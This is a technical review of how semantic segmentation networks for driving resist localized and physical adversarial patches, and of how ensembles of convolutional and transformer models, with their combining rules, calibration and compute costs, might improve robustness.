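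All five networks are convolutional, but their vulnerability ranges from slight to almost total. Context seems to explain the differences in the table better than accuracy does, although Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. DANet is only one point more accurate than FCN but far easier to fool from a distance, and DRN is more vulnerable than FCN despite being less accurate. PSPNet's jump from 11 to 83 percent as the region grows matches what Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues later saw.

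An attacker can fool a network more effectively by choosing which part of the image to change. Nakka and Salzmann searched for the patches of static scenery that most affected how moving objects were labeled, and kept only enough of them to cover 5 percent of that scenery. PSANet then gave 44 percent of the targeted pixels the label the attacker wanted, compared with 21 percent each for PSPNet and DANet and 1 percent for FCN.

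### Context use or the label "transformer"

If the use of distant context causes the weakness, a convolutional network with image-wide attention should be fragile, and a transformer-like network without attention should not. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both cases in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. They attacked a 150-by-150-pixel square in a corner of images from ADE20K, which has 150 classes. The goal was to make the model replace every class in the scene with a particular class that didn't occur there. The score is the mIoU between the model's output and those false labels, so a high score means a successful attack.

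| Model | Type of backbone | Attention | Match with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt | convolutional | none | 5.9 |
| FCN with ResNet-101 | convolutional | none | 7.0 |
| FPN with PoolFormer | transformer layout, pooling instead of attention | none | 9.6 |
| UPerNet with Swin | transformer | within local windows | 20.8 |
| Nonlocal with ResNet-50 | convolutional | whole image | 40.4 |
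| SegFormer | transformer | whole image | 49.3 |
| Segmenter with ViT | transformer | whole image | 74.6 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | transformer | whole image | 79.2 |

PoolFormer arranges its layers like a transformer but replaces attention with pooling over neighbouring positions, and it resists attacks almost as well as the convolutional networks. Nonlocal, a convolutional network with one added image-wide attention step, is much closer to SegFormer in robustness. On Cityscapes, when an attacker alters a 100 by 100 square in the corner to cause any wrong labels, SegFormer's mIoU falls from 78.6 to 23.6 and Nonlocal's from 76.1 to 25.5. The two Swin models, whose attention stays within local windows, score 35.6 and 37.8 under the same attack.

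How much of the image a network uses as context predicts its weakness to localized attacks better than whether it is a transformer. But context doesn't explain all the variation. Among the models with image-wide attention, scores on ADE20K range from 40 to 79, perhaps partly because of differences in training or output layers. DeepLabV3 also withstands localized attacks better than PSPNet, even though one of the parallel branches in its standard design averages over the whole image. A global path seems to do less harm when the output doesn't depend heavily on it.

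Yuan and colleagues also note that an earlier study of image classifiers, which perturbed the whole image, found the opposite order, with Swin less robust than a transformer with global attention. A classifier with global attention may still find usable evidence elsewhere when the region it relies on most is corrupted. A segmentation model under a localized attack already has clean evidence almost everywhere, and global attention risks spreading the corruption to those clean regions. Rankings from whole-image attacks are therefore a poor guide to choosing ensemble members for localized attacks.

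The most direct evidence about attention comes from experiments that change it. Yuan and colleagues rescale the attention scores to lie between 0 and log((N − 1) · T / (1 − T)), where N is the number of tiles and T is a chosen limit. This caps each attention weight at T, which a weight reaches only when its score is at the top of the range and the others are 0. They set T to 0.3. On ADE20K, the cap lowered SegFormer's match with the false labels from 49.3 to 34.1 and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. Randomly dropping half of the attention weights, without the cap, lowered the match only to 46.8. With both changes together, SegFormer's mIoU under attack on Cityscapes rose from 23.6 to 32.7.

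Attention therefore accounts for a substantial part of the damage, but 32.7 is still far below the clean score of 78.0. One reason may be that the limit applies to each tile separately, and the attacked square covers many tiles. Ten tiles at the maximum score could together take about 81 percent of the weight if all the other scores were 0. Altering SegFormer's attention can make it somewhat less fragile, and Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that pairing it with a convolutional model would still help.

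### Patches in simulators and on the street

In all of these tests, the researchers changed the image file. Nesti and colleagues tested patches on Cityscapes images, in a driving simulator and outdoors to measure how much of a patch's effect remains when it is placed in the scene instead.

Tests on Cityscapes compared each computed patch with a random pattern of the same size, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of covering part of the scene. PSPNet's mIoU was 0.73 with the random pattern and 0.23 with a patch of 200 by 400 pixels computed to remain effective under changes in position, size and noise. In the same comparison, BiSeNet fell from 0.61 to 0.29, ICNet from 0.67 to 0.50 and DDRNet from 0.71 to 0.59. Patches computed for one fixed position did more damage, reducing PSPNet's mIoU to 0.00.

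Nesti and colleagues also placed the patches on billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres at three places in a three-dimensional town rendered by the simulator, CARLA, and photographed them from a simulated car. The fixed-position patches, which had been the strongest on Cityscapes, lowered mIoU here by at most 0.02 compared with a random pattern. The more robust patches did better, and a third type usually did best. For this type, the attacker knows where the billboard stands and computes exactly how it will appear from each viewpoint, yet these patches lowered mIoU by only 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the network and the place. The comparison with the pasted patches is rough because the billboards take up a different share of the image, but a patch that works on image files clearly won't necessarily work in a simulated scene.

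For the outdoor test, the team collected 1,000 images with a dashboard camera, computed a patch for ICNet and printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster. The poster changed the labels over a sizeable area, while a random poster did not. Distant parts of the picture kept their labels, however, and the effect faded as the camera moved away. In their larger follow-up, Rossolini and colleagues also found that the damage often stays close to the patch.

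These results are only partly reassuring. Nesti and colleagues ran their printed test on ICNet, which they had found to be the most robust of their networks on Cityscapes. They couldn't do an outdoor test of the patch tailored to a known location, although that patch had worked best in the simulator. They say such tests are hard to run because the street corner must be quiet, large rigid prints are expensive, and the weather changes during the day. Kontár and Horváth report a smaller success with a patch that they computed in simulation, printed and attached to a toy cylinder, which their network then labeled as a cube. They say a more thorough study is needed.

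Damage near the patch can also be serious if the patch is in the right place. A billboard that disrupts only predictions for its own surroundings may have little effect on driving, but a patch on the road lies where the car is about to go. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises patches as manhole covers to attack both segmentation models and models that estimate depth from a single camera. The attack worked in simulated driving tests.

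*AdvScene* (2026) points out that people build the streets, surfaces and objects in simulators by hand, so a simulated corner may not match any real place where someone might put a patch. It instead reconstructs real scenes from photographs and tests patches in them under controlled conditions. It also cites APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural scenes, as evidence that physical patches can affect real perception systems. But APRICOT and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) both concern object detectors, and Nesti and colleagues found segmentation models harder to fool than models for tasks such as classification.

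The main gap in the evidence for choosing ensemble members is that Nesti and colleagues and Kontár and Horváth tested printed attacks only on convolutional networks. The evidence for SegFormer's weakness comes from perturbed image files. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues train a single patch to work on both transformers and convolutional networks, but a printed patch would also have to work under real street conditions. Against a SegFormer, it might disrupt the segmentation well beyond the area around the patch, since attention doesn't weaken with distance. A test using the same poster design, with the pattern computed separately for a SegFormer and for DeepLabV3, would show whether the convolutional network keeps its advantage against printed attacks.

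## What combining models can gain, and what it costs

SegFormers withstand noise better than DeepLabV3 but are more vulnerable to localized attacks. Merging the two helps mainly at pixels where only one of them is right. The number of such pixels depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

### How overlap limits the gain

Suppose two models each label 80 percent of pixels correctly and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of pixels, so a perfect selector, which picks the correct label whenever at least one model predicts it, would reach 96 percent accuracy. The selector's accuracy would fall to 88 percent if the second model repeated 60 percent of the first model's errors, and to 80 percent if it repeated all of them. Averaging the models' probabilities can occasionally do better than a perfect selector, because it can recover the correct label when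 both models are wrong. If one model ranks car first and the other ranks wall first, but both rank the correct label, road, a close second, road may have the highest average.

In practice, there is no sure way to tell which model is right, but a system with three models can take a majority vote. If each model chooses correctly between two classes 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the vote is correct when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6 percent. Five such models would reach 94.2 percent. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) cites a proof by Hansen and Salamon that the error falls to zero as independent models are added, provided that each is wrong less than half the time, but notes that such assumptions rarely hold in practice.

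The requirement that each model be right more than half the time matters inside damaged areas. If three independent models are each right on only 40 percent of the pixels there, a majority vote between two classes is right on about 35 percent, which is worse than using one model. With 19 classes, the wrong votes may split among several labels, so the threshold differs, but voting still fails wherever most models agree on the same wrong label.

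Errors overlap partly because some pixels are hard for every model. Suppose each model is wrong on 5 percent of the easy pixels, which make up three quarters of the image, and on 65 percent of the rest, such as object outlines and distant pedestrians. Each model is then right on 80 percent of all pixels. Even if the errors are independent within each group, two models are both wrong on 10.75 percent of pixels, so the perfect selector reaches only 89.25 percent. The three-model vote reaches 81.5 percent, barely better than a single model, compared with 89.6 percent if errors were independent across the whole image.

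Training models on the same data increases the overlap between their errors. Networks trained on Cityscapes learn from the same 2,975 images, with the same rare classes and labelling mistakes. Errors also tend to cluster within an image, because a network that mistakes a van for a wall usually mislabels hundreds of adjoining pixels. An image of two million pixels therefore offers far fewer than two million independent chances for one model to correct another, and the overlap between models' errors can vary greatly from image to image.

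### What disagreement does for the average error

Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1994 exactly how disagreement helps when models predict a number. Let q₁ to qₘ be the predictions of m models, q̄ their mean and y the true value. Then

(q̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)².

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second, called the ambiguity, is their spread around the mean. If the true value is 1 and two models predict 0.9 and 0.5, their average squared error is 0.13 and the ambiguity is 0.04, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.09. This is lower than the members' average but much higher than the first model's squared error of 0.01. The formula guarantees only that the ensemble is at least as good as the average member.

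Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite this formula as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and plain averaging. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) show in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the formula also applies to class probabilities when the error is measured by the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

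But a better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better label. Suppose there are two classes, and three models give a pixel's correct class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Two of the three label the pixel correctly. The mean is 0.4, so the ensemble labels it wrongly, even though its Brier score is better than the members' average.

Wood and colleagues extend the formula to other measures of error, or losses, including cross-entropy. Leaving aside noise in the labels,

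expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

Bias is the error of a model's typical prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to another. Diversity is the expected spread of the members' predictions around their combined prediction. The formula requires a combining rule that matches the loss. For cross-entropy, that rule is a normalized geometric mean of the probabilities, but Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use a plain average.

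Diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. In one of Wood and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units each was more diverse than an ensemble of networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks performed better because each network was more accurate. Adding a weak model just because it is different can therefore make an ensemble worse.

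The formula fails for losses that count each label as either right or wrong, as pixel accuracy does. For these losses, Wood and colleagues measure the effect of diversity as the members' average error rate minus the ensemble's. This difference can be negative, and they prove that it always depends on the true labels, whichever combining rule is used. So we need labelled test images to tell whether combining a SegFormer with a convolutional network helps, because the amount they disagree can't show this by itself.

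### Do different models make different errors?

The largest tests come from image classification. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models on ImageNet. It paired ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with increasingly different models. These ranged from the same network trained from a different random start, through models with other training settings, architectures and training objectives, to models trained on other data. Most of the analysis used only models with accuracies between 74 and 78 percent, so that a more accurate partner couldn't explain the gain from combining models.

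Along this sequence, the pair's accuracy grew, as did the share of images that only one of its models classified correctly. The best partner for ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which learned from images and their captions. ResNet-50 alone scored 76.5 percent and ALIGN 75.5, while together they scored 83.4, a large gain. If their errors had been independent, a selector that always chose the correct model when either was right would have reached about 94 percent.

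The models also specialized. CLIP, another model trained on images with text, did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture specialized less, and not in any particular group of classes. A SegFormer and a DeepLabV3 both trained on Cityscapes probably belong near the middle of the sequence, so combining them may help less on ordinary images than combining ResNet-50 and ALIGN did.

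Abe and colleagues tested whether an ensemble offers anything that a better single model doesn't. Across many single classifiers, accuracy on ordinary test images largely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, such as corrupted photographs or images from another collection. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted images than their members, but only by about as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary images predicted. This was also true when Abe and colleagues combined four models with different architectures but similar accuracy.

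They also found that one wider network performed as well as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on the same images, as their gains over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images.

The two studies are compatible: Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues show that the right partner can raise a model's accuracy a lot, and Abe and colleagues show that such gains don't bring extra robustness by themselves. But Abe and colleagues picked ensemble members at random from groups of similar accuracy, whereas the convolutional-transformer pair combines models chosen for opposite weaknesses. The link between ordinary and shifted accuracy is also weaker in the benchmark of localized damage, where DDRNet-23 was the most accurate model on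 undamaged images but far from the most robust. The result from Abe and colleagues is a good reason to test a larger single model alongside any ensemble, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from this pair.

### Results for segmentation

Three studies compare segmentation ensembles with single models. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of nnU-Net, a convolutional design, from different random starts. They tested the copies on clean Cityscapes images and on images with noise, blur, excess brightness, compression or fog across the whole image. In *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation*, Bıçakçı (2026) combined models on ordinary street panoramas from Mersin in Türkiye. In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, Wang, Huang and colleagues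 (2026) combined three models on off-road scenes photographed from four robot platforms.

| Study | Images | Members | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirscher and colleagues | Cityscapes, clean | five of the same architecture | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| Kirscher and colleagues | Cityscapes, strong corruption | five of the same architecture | 58.3 | 68.2 |
| Bıçakçı | street panoramas | three of the same architecture | 59.67 (best member) | 59.85 |
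| Bıçakçı | street panoramas | two of different designs, equal weights | 59.67 (best member) | 58.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | off-road scenes | three with different encoders and pretraining | 75.12 (best member) | 75.40 |

The rows use different measures, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly. Kirscher and colleagues report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the true and predicted areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. The others report mIoU, which Wang and colleagues average over fine and coarse classes.

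The nnU-Net ensemble gained more under strong corruption (9.9 points) than on clean images (6.4). But Kirscher and colleagues compare it with one model, which wasn't necessarily the best of the five. This choice can matter a lot. Bıçakçı's three models scored 57.97, 58.73 and 59.67, so their ensemble beat the average member by 1.06 points but the best one by only 0.18. The gain may also be small because all three started from the same pretrained segmentation model, which leaves less room for them to differ.

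Bıçakçı found that, with a later version of the same architecture, five models scored only 0.02 points more than three. Adding a model trained on larger images to the three raised the score by 0.52 points (95 percent interval 0.02 to 1.02, estimated by resampling the 84 validation images).

Combining models of different designs didn't improve the score in Bıçakçı's tests. The first added model used similar pretrained features with a simpler output layer. It scored 54.7, five points below the best model, and didn't help even at a weight of only 25 percent. Adding Mask2Former, which predicts a set of masks and a class for each, or the convolutional YOLO26 lowered the score at every weight tested. The added models were all clearly weaker, and their differences didn't make up for that. SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabV3-ResNet are much closer to each other in accuracy on undamaged images.

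Wang and colleagues also combined models of unequal strength, with validation scores of 75.1, 72.9 and 72.6. They gave each model more weight on the classes where it had done well in validation. This probably helped keep the weaker models from making the ensemble worse, but the gain was still only 0.28 points.

### The BRAVO challenge

None of those tests included flare or unexpected objects, but the 2024 BRAVO challenge did. According to *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, it had 656 street scenes with computer-inserted objects, as well as the flare and raindrop images. Models received the combined score for accuracy and confidence on ordinary classes, and another score for how well their low confidence identified unfamiliar objects. The final ranking used the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

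Michael Smith and Frank Ferrie of McGill University entered an ensemble that averaged the softmax outputs of two Mask2Former models and HMSA, a network that combines predictions made at several image scales.

| Entry | Ordinary classes | Unfamiliar objects | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMSA alone | 70.6 | 24.2 | 36.0 |
| RbA, a Mask2Former with another confidence score | 27.7 | 59.2 | 37.7 |
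| Ensemble of three models | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| DINOv2, single model | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |

The ensemble was worse than HMSA on ordinary classes and slightly worse than RbA on unfamiliar objects, but its final score was far higher than either's because it had no severe weakness. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues hope for this kind of benefit from their pair, but they also require the pair to match the specialist on each threat, and this ensemble would fail that requirement. A single model with strong pretraining easily beat the ensemble, which supports Abe and colleagues' argument.

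In the track that allowed more training data, Smith and Ferrie also combined HMSA networks trained on different driving datasets, but this raised the score for unfamiliar objects only from 24.2 to 29.4. Adding the two Mask2Former models raised it to 54.0. Different training data had given the largest gains on ImageNet, but here a different architecture helped much more, presumably because Mask2Former was already good at this task.

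### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 percent of the pixels it labels with 80 percent confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups pixels by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Calibration also affects which labels an ensemble assigns, because an overconfident member has too much influence on the average. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to calibrate all their models to get the most from combining them.

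Averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree, which helps if they are overconfident. In Kirscher and colleagues' tests, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.063 to 0.044 on clean Cityscapes images and from 0.153 to 0.087 under strong corruption. Temperature scaling, which takes less compute, reduced ECE more on the clean images. Before softmax, it divides all the scores by one number, which was fitted here on 50 labelled images. Applying it to the ensemble reduced ECE further, to 0.011 on clean images and 0.062 under strong corruption, without changing any predicted labels.

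Ensembles can improve calibration more than temperature scaling does when conditions change more. *DA-Cal* (2026) tested methods that adapt a model from labelled video-game scenes to unlabelled Cityscapes images. With one of them, DAFormer, ECE was 0.126 without calibration, 0.103 with temperature scaling fitted on the game scenes and 0.091 with an ensemble. Ensembles also did best with the three other methods.

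But averaging doesn't always improve calibration. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of U-Nets, another convolutional design, had the best segmentation scores on a set of driving images but was less well calibrated than a single U-Net. In the BRAVO challenge, the three-model ensemble had an ECE of 52.7 percent, against about 2 percent for DINOv2. The ensemble's mIoU was 73.9, so it must have been right on most pixels. Overconfidence can't produce such a large calibration error in an accurate model, which means the ensemble's confidence was far too low.

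The cause may be how Smith and Ferrie converted Mask2Former's scores. Mask2Former adds up products of probabilities, so its class scores may already lie close to 0 or 1. Bıçakçı warns against applying softmax to such scores. If one of 19 classes scores 1 and the rest score 0, softmax gives the top class a probability of only 13 percent. Averaging two such models with a third that gives the same class nearly 100 percent yields 42 percent. If the label is right 95 percent of the time, the ensemble's confidence is 53 points below its accuracy.

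*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* doesn't test this explanation, but the low confidence clearly affected the ranking. Calculated from the published averages, the ensemble's score for ordinary classes would rise from about 65 to about 74, above HMSA's, if its ECE were 2 percent instead of 52.7. The ensemble may therefore have labelled pixels better than its score suggests.

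### Running time, memory and energy

An ensemble has to run every member on every image. Bıçakçı timed this on an RTX 5090, a fast desktop graphics card, using large transformers on panoramas of 512 by 1024 pixels. The times include reading each image and saving the result.

| Method | mIoU | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 59.67 | 0.09 s |
| One model, three image sizes, each also mirrored | 60.67 | 0.20 s |
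| Three models | 59.85 | 0.62 s |
| Three models, three image sizes, each also mirrored | 60.95 | 0.97 s |

Running three models took 6.6 times as long as running one, not three times, because the program moved each model onto the graphics card in turn for every image. This kept peak memory at 2.3 gigabytes, the same as for one model. Keeping all three on the card would avoid the delay but require more memory. A network with 300 million weights, stored at four bytes each, needs 1.2 gigabytes for the weights alone.

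Running the best model on resized and mirrored copies of each image raised mIoU by one point, more than five times the gain from adding two models, and took a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also gained about 1.5 points this way on validation images of off-road scenes. Combining their three encoders gained 0.28 points but required 3.79 billion weights, 4.5 times as many as the best encoder alone.

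Driving models are much smaller, and a vehicle's computer is usually slower than a desktop card, so these times don't carry over directly. If a vehicle's camera records 30 images per second, the computer has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. A network that takes 20 milliseconds is fast enough, but two such networks run one after the other take 40 milliseconds and can process only 25 images per second. Running them at the same time avoids this delay only if the processor has enough spare capacity.

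Bıçakçı gives no energy figures. If the processor draws constant power, energy use is proportional to running time, so adding a second network of the same size roughly doubles the energy used per image. Measuring the pair on a vehicle's computer would be more useful than this estimate, because power and running time both depend on the hardware.

### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods imitate an ensemble with a single network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, so it saves memory but not running time. BatchEnsemble gives each member its own small set of factors that modify shared weights. MIMO trains one network to make several predictions in one pass. Abe and colleagues found that neither these three methods nor full ensembles made image classifiers more robust than expected from their accuracy on ordinary images.

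In the segmentation experiments in *DA-Cal*, Monte Carlo dropout achieved most of the calibration improvement of a full ensemble. With the adaptation method DAFormer, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.126 to 0.104, about two thirds of the ensemble's reduction. With MIC, another adaptation method, it achieved 85 percent of the ensemble's reduction.

*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) saves training time by adding random noise to a network's weights to create new members. In a classification test on corrupted images, it was about as accurate as a standard ensemble but clearly worse calibrated. It takes no less compute to run than a standard ensemble, because every member is still a separate network.

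All these methods vary a single architecture, so they can't reproduce the difference between a SegFormer and a convolutional network. Two models could share a backbone and differ only in their later layers, but corruption of the shared features would then affect both. Some useful differences might remain, since Nakka and Salzmann's networks had the same type of backbone but different context modules, and their vulnerability to distant attacks varied widely. However, those networks were separate, so this would still need to be tested on models that share backbone weights.

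Distillation avoids the extra computation of running several models by training a single student network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. The student can retain some of the ensemble's accuracy, but an ordinary student gives only one prediction, so disagreement between members can no longer serve as a warning. It also has just one architecture, so if it is a SegFormer, an attacker may still be able to exploit its attention. The student would learn little about the members' different strengths from clean images, since those strengths show up mostly on damaged ones. Including damaged images in its training would probably help, though a model trained without distillation could learn from them too.

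Another option is to add a small specialized part to one model. *LiDSeg* (2026) adds a branch based on a haze-removal network to BiSeNetV2, a real-time convolutional model, and tests it on Cityscapes scenes with synthetic fog. With a large branch, simply joining the two sets of features gave an average mIoU of 67.1, while a fusion module gave 75.4. Both versions needed about 446 billion arithmetic operations per image. A lighter branch with simple joining scored 66.1 and needed 111 billion. Changing how the features were combined therefore affected mIoU much more than changing the size of the branch. But operation counts only roughly predict running time, and a branch designed for fog may do little against glare or sensor noise.

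## Fixed rules for combining predictions at each pixel

A combining rule turns the outputs of an ensemble's members at each pixel into one label. A fixed rule uses the same formula at every pixel of every image. Let pᵢ(k) be the probability that member i gives to class k, zᵢ(k) its score for that class before softmax, and wᵢ its weight, where the weights add up to 1. Each rule computes one number per class and picks the class with the highest number.

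| Rule | Number computed for class k |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean of probabilities | Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(k) |
| Weighted mean of scores | Σ wᵢ · zᵢ(k) |
| Product | Π pᵢ(k)^wᵢ |
| Maximum confidence | the largest pᵢ(k) of any member |
| Majority vote | the number of members whose most probable class is k |

The pair that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues propose uses the first rule, with weights γ and 1 − γ.

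Multiplying probabilities and averaging scores always give the same label, because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the score minus a term that is the same for every class. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) gives the proof. A product of many small probabilities can round to zero on a computer, so *ANDHRA Bandersnatch* (2024) adds logarithms instead. It first adds a small constant to each probability because zero has no logarithm.

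### How the rules disagree

Suppose three members assign a pixel road probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, and the rest to car. The mean is 0.60 for road and 0.40 for car, so averaging labels the pixel road. A majority vote labels it car, because two of the three members give car a probability of 0.55. The vote gives a narrow margin the same weight as a wide one. This is a drawback if the first member's confidence is justified, but an advantage if an attacker caused it. Defences that vote over masked copies of an image depend on this advantage.

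Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) show in *StableTTA* that three rules can pick three different classes from the same outputs. The numbers below are an example.

| | Road | Sidewalk | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.949 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Second member | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third member | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mean | **0.350** | 0.317 | 0.334 |
| Plain product | 0.0024 | **0.0101** | 0.0003 |
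| Votes | 1 | 0 | **2** |

The product picks sidewalk, which no member ranked first, because a single probability near zero almost rules a class out. The minimum rule scores each class by its lowest probability, so any one member can similarly rule a class out. *Fuzzy Rank-based Late Fusion Technique for Cytology image Segmentation* (2024) compares this rule with the mean and maximum rules.

With two members, the mean, the product and the maximum all follow the more confident member if only two classes are plausible and the weights are equal. Majority voting can't resolve disagreements, because every one is a tie. If ties always went to the convolutional network, the ensemble would produce that network's label at every pixel and the SegFormer would have no effect. *EDC3* (Kuiry, Das and colleagues, 2020) settles split votes by comparing confidence, which with two members is the same as the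 maximum-confidence rule.

*FLOSS* (2025) uses a form of that rule for segmentation. It selects text prompts that work especially well for particular classes and treats each as an expert on its class. At each pixel, it uses only the experts that predict their own class and takes the label from the one with the highest softmax probability. About 2 percent of pixels have no such expert and get their label from a default classifier. Choosing the expert with the highest probability makes sense when a high probability signals expertise, but under attack it may only mean that the attack worked.

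### Calibration and score scale

When predictions are combined by averaging probabilities, an overconfident member has more influence than its weight alone would give it. Dividing all of a model's scores by the same positive number never changes its own labels, but it can change the ensemble's. Suppose one member scores road 2 and car 0, which gives road a probability of 0.88. The other scores road 0 and car 1, which gives car a probability of 0.73. The mean probability for road is 0.57, so the pixel is labeled road. If the first member's scores were four times smaller, its probability for road would be 0.62. The mean would drop to 0.45 and the pixel would be labeled car, even though each member would still give the same class the higher score.

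When the rule averages scores, doubling a member's scores has the same effect on the label as doubling its weight, and scores have no upper limit. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but converting scores to probabilities loses information. With two classes, score gaps of 8 and 16 both become probabilities above 0.999, so the mean hardly distinguishes a confident member from an extremely confident one. *HEDGE* (2026), an ensemble for detecting AI-generated images, averages scores because softmax can hide disagreement between its members.

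Tests on image and video classification partly support averaging scores. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined two to eight models, some working on sound and others on video. At every ensemble size, averaging scores was the most accurate, followed by averaging calibrated probabilities and then uncalibrated ones. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues' SegFormer and DeepLabV3 also differ in design, so the pair might label ordinary images better with averaged scores, or at least with averaged calibrated probabilities. However, these tests didn't include an attacker who can make one model's scores extreme.

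### Matching pixels and classes

All the rules assume that the members' outputs refer to the same pixels and the same classes. Many networks predict at a quarter or an eighth of the image's resolution, so their outputs must be enlarged to a common size before merging. Enlarging scores and enlarging probabilities can give different labels near borders. Suppose road leads car by 6 points in one coarse cell and trails it by 1 in the next. For a pixel three quarters of the way towards the second cell, interpolating the scores gives road a lead of 0.75, so the pixel is labelled road. Interpolating the probabilities gives road a probability of only 0.45, so the pixel is labelled car. Interpolating the labels themselves makes no sense, because the usual Cityscapes numbering has road as 0, sidewalk as 1 and building as 2, and the average of road and building would be sidewalk.

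To combine predictions from two models trained on the same 19 Cityscapes classes, the models only need to list the classes in the same order. If one model distinguishes cars from trucks and the other has only a vehicle class, the first model's probabilities for car and truck (not its raw scores) should be added before merging. Otherwise, a model that gives 0.35 to car, 0.25 to truck and 0.40 to building would count as favouring building, although it gives vehicles 0.60 in total.

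Some models, including the Mask2Former models in the BRAVO ensemble, predict whole masks instead of separate scores for each pixel. *Pyramid Fusion Transformer for Semantic Segmentation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn such outputs into labels. For each class k, its model predicts a probability aₖ that the class occurs in the image, and a mask value mₖ between 0 and 1 at each position. The label at each position is the class with the largest aₖ · mₖ. The masks may overlap, so these products needn't add up to 1. For example, road might get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, sidewalk 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and car 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which add up to 1.215.

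Such products can't be averaged directly with ordinary probabilities. Applying softmax to them would flatten the differences, as may have happened in the BRAVO ensemble. Dividing each product by their total keeps the proportions and gives 0.59, 0.37 and 0.04. But where no mask covers a pixel well, this division can make weak evidence look like confidence. For example, products of 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.67 and 0.33. Giving the mask model less weight wherever its total is small might be safer.

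Another option is to merge the masks themselves. *MedSAM2-Anatomy* (2026) produces several candidate masks of the same structure in a medical scan and keeps every point that any candidate contains, because requiring half of the candidates to agree wore away boundaries and thin structures. In a street scene, this rule might preserve a pole that only one member detects, but it would also let a single fooled member add false objects. *StAR* (2026) instead groups masks whose intersection over union exceeds 0.85, so candidates count as agreeing when they outline nearly the same object.

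### When a healthy member outweighs a fooled one

Suppose an attack fools one member of a pair while the other, the healthy member, still labels the pixel correctly. Let h(y) be the probability that the healthy member gives to the true class y, h(j) its probability for a wrong class j, and w its weight. In the worst case, the fooled member is certain of j. The true class then gets w · h(y) in the weighted mean, and the wrong class gets w · h(j) + (1 − w). The true class wins if

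h(y) − h(j) > (1 − w) / w.

If j is the healthy member's strongest wrong class, the left side is its margin.

| Weight of the healthy member | Margin it needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 1.00 (impossible) |
| 0.6 | more than 0.67 |
| 0.7 | more than 0.43 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.11 |

Suppose that at one pixel the healthy member gives road a probability of 0.88 and fence 0.08, a margin of 0.80, while the fooled member gives fence a probability of 1. If the healthy member's weight in the average is w = 0.5, road gets 0.44 and fence 0.54, so the ensemble mislabels the pixel. At w = 0.6, road gets 0.528 and fence 0.448, so the label is correct. When w is below 0.5, no margin is large enough to outweigh the fooled member's prediction.

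A fooled member that isn't certain is easier to outweigh. If it scores fence above road by d, the healthy member's margin only has to exceed d · (1 − w)/w. With equal weights and d = 0.7, the margin of 0.80 would be enough.

Averaging scores gives weaker protection than averaging probabilities. In the same example with w = 0.6, the healthy member assigns road 11 times the probability of fence. When the rule averages scores, the fooled member can override the healthy one by making fence more than 11^1.5, or about 36, times as likely as road, for example with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. When the rule averages probabilities, it can't do so even with complete certainty. Maximum confidence protects least, because the rule uses the fooled member's prediction whenever that member is more confident than the healthy one.

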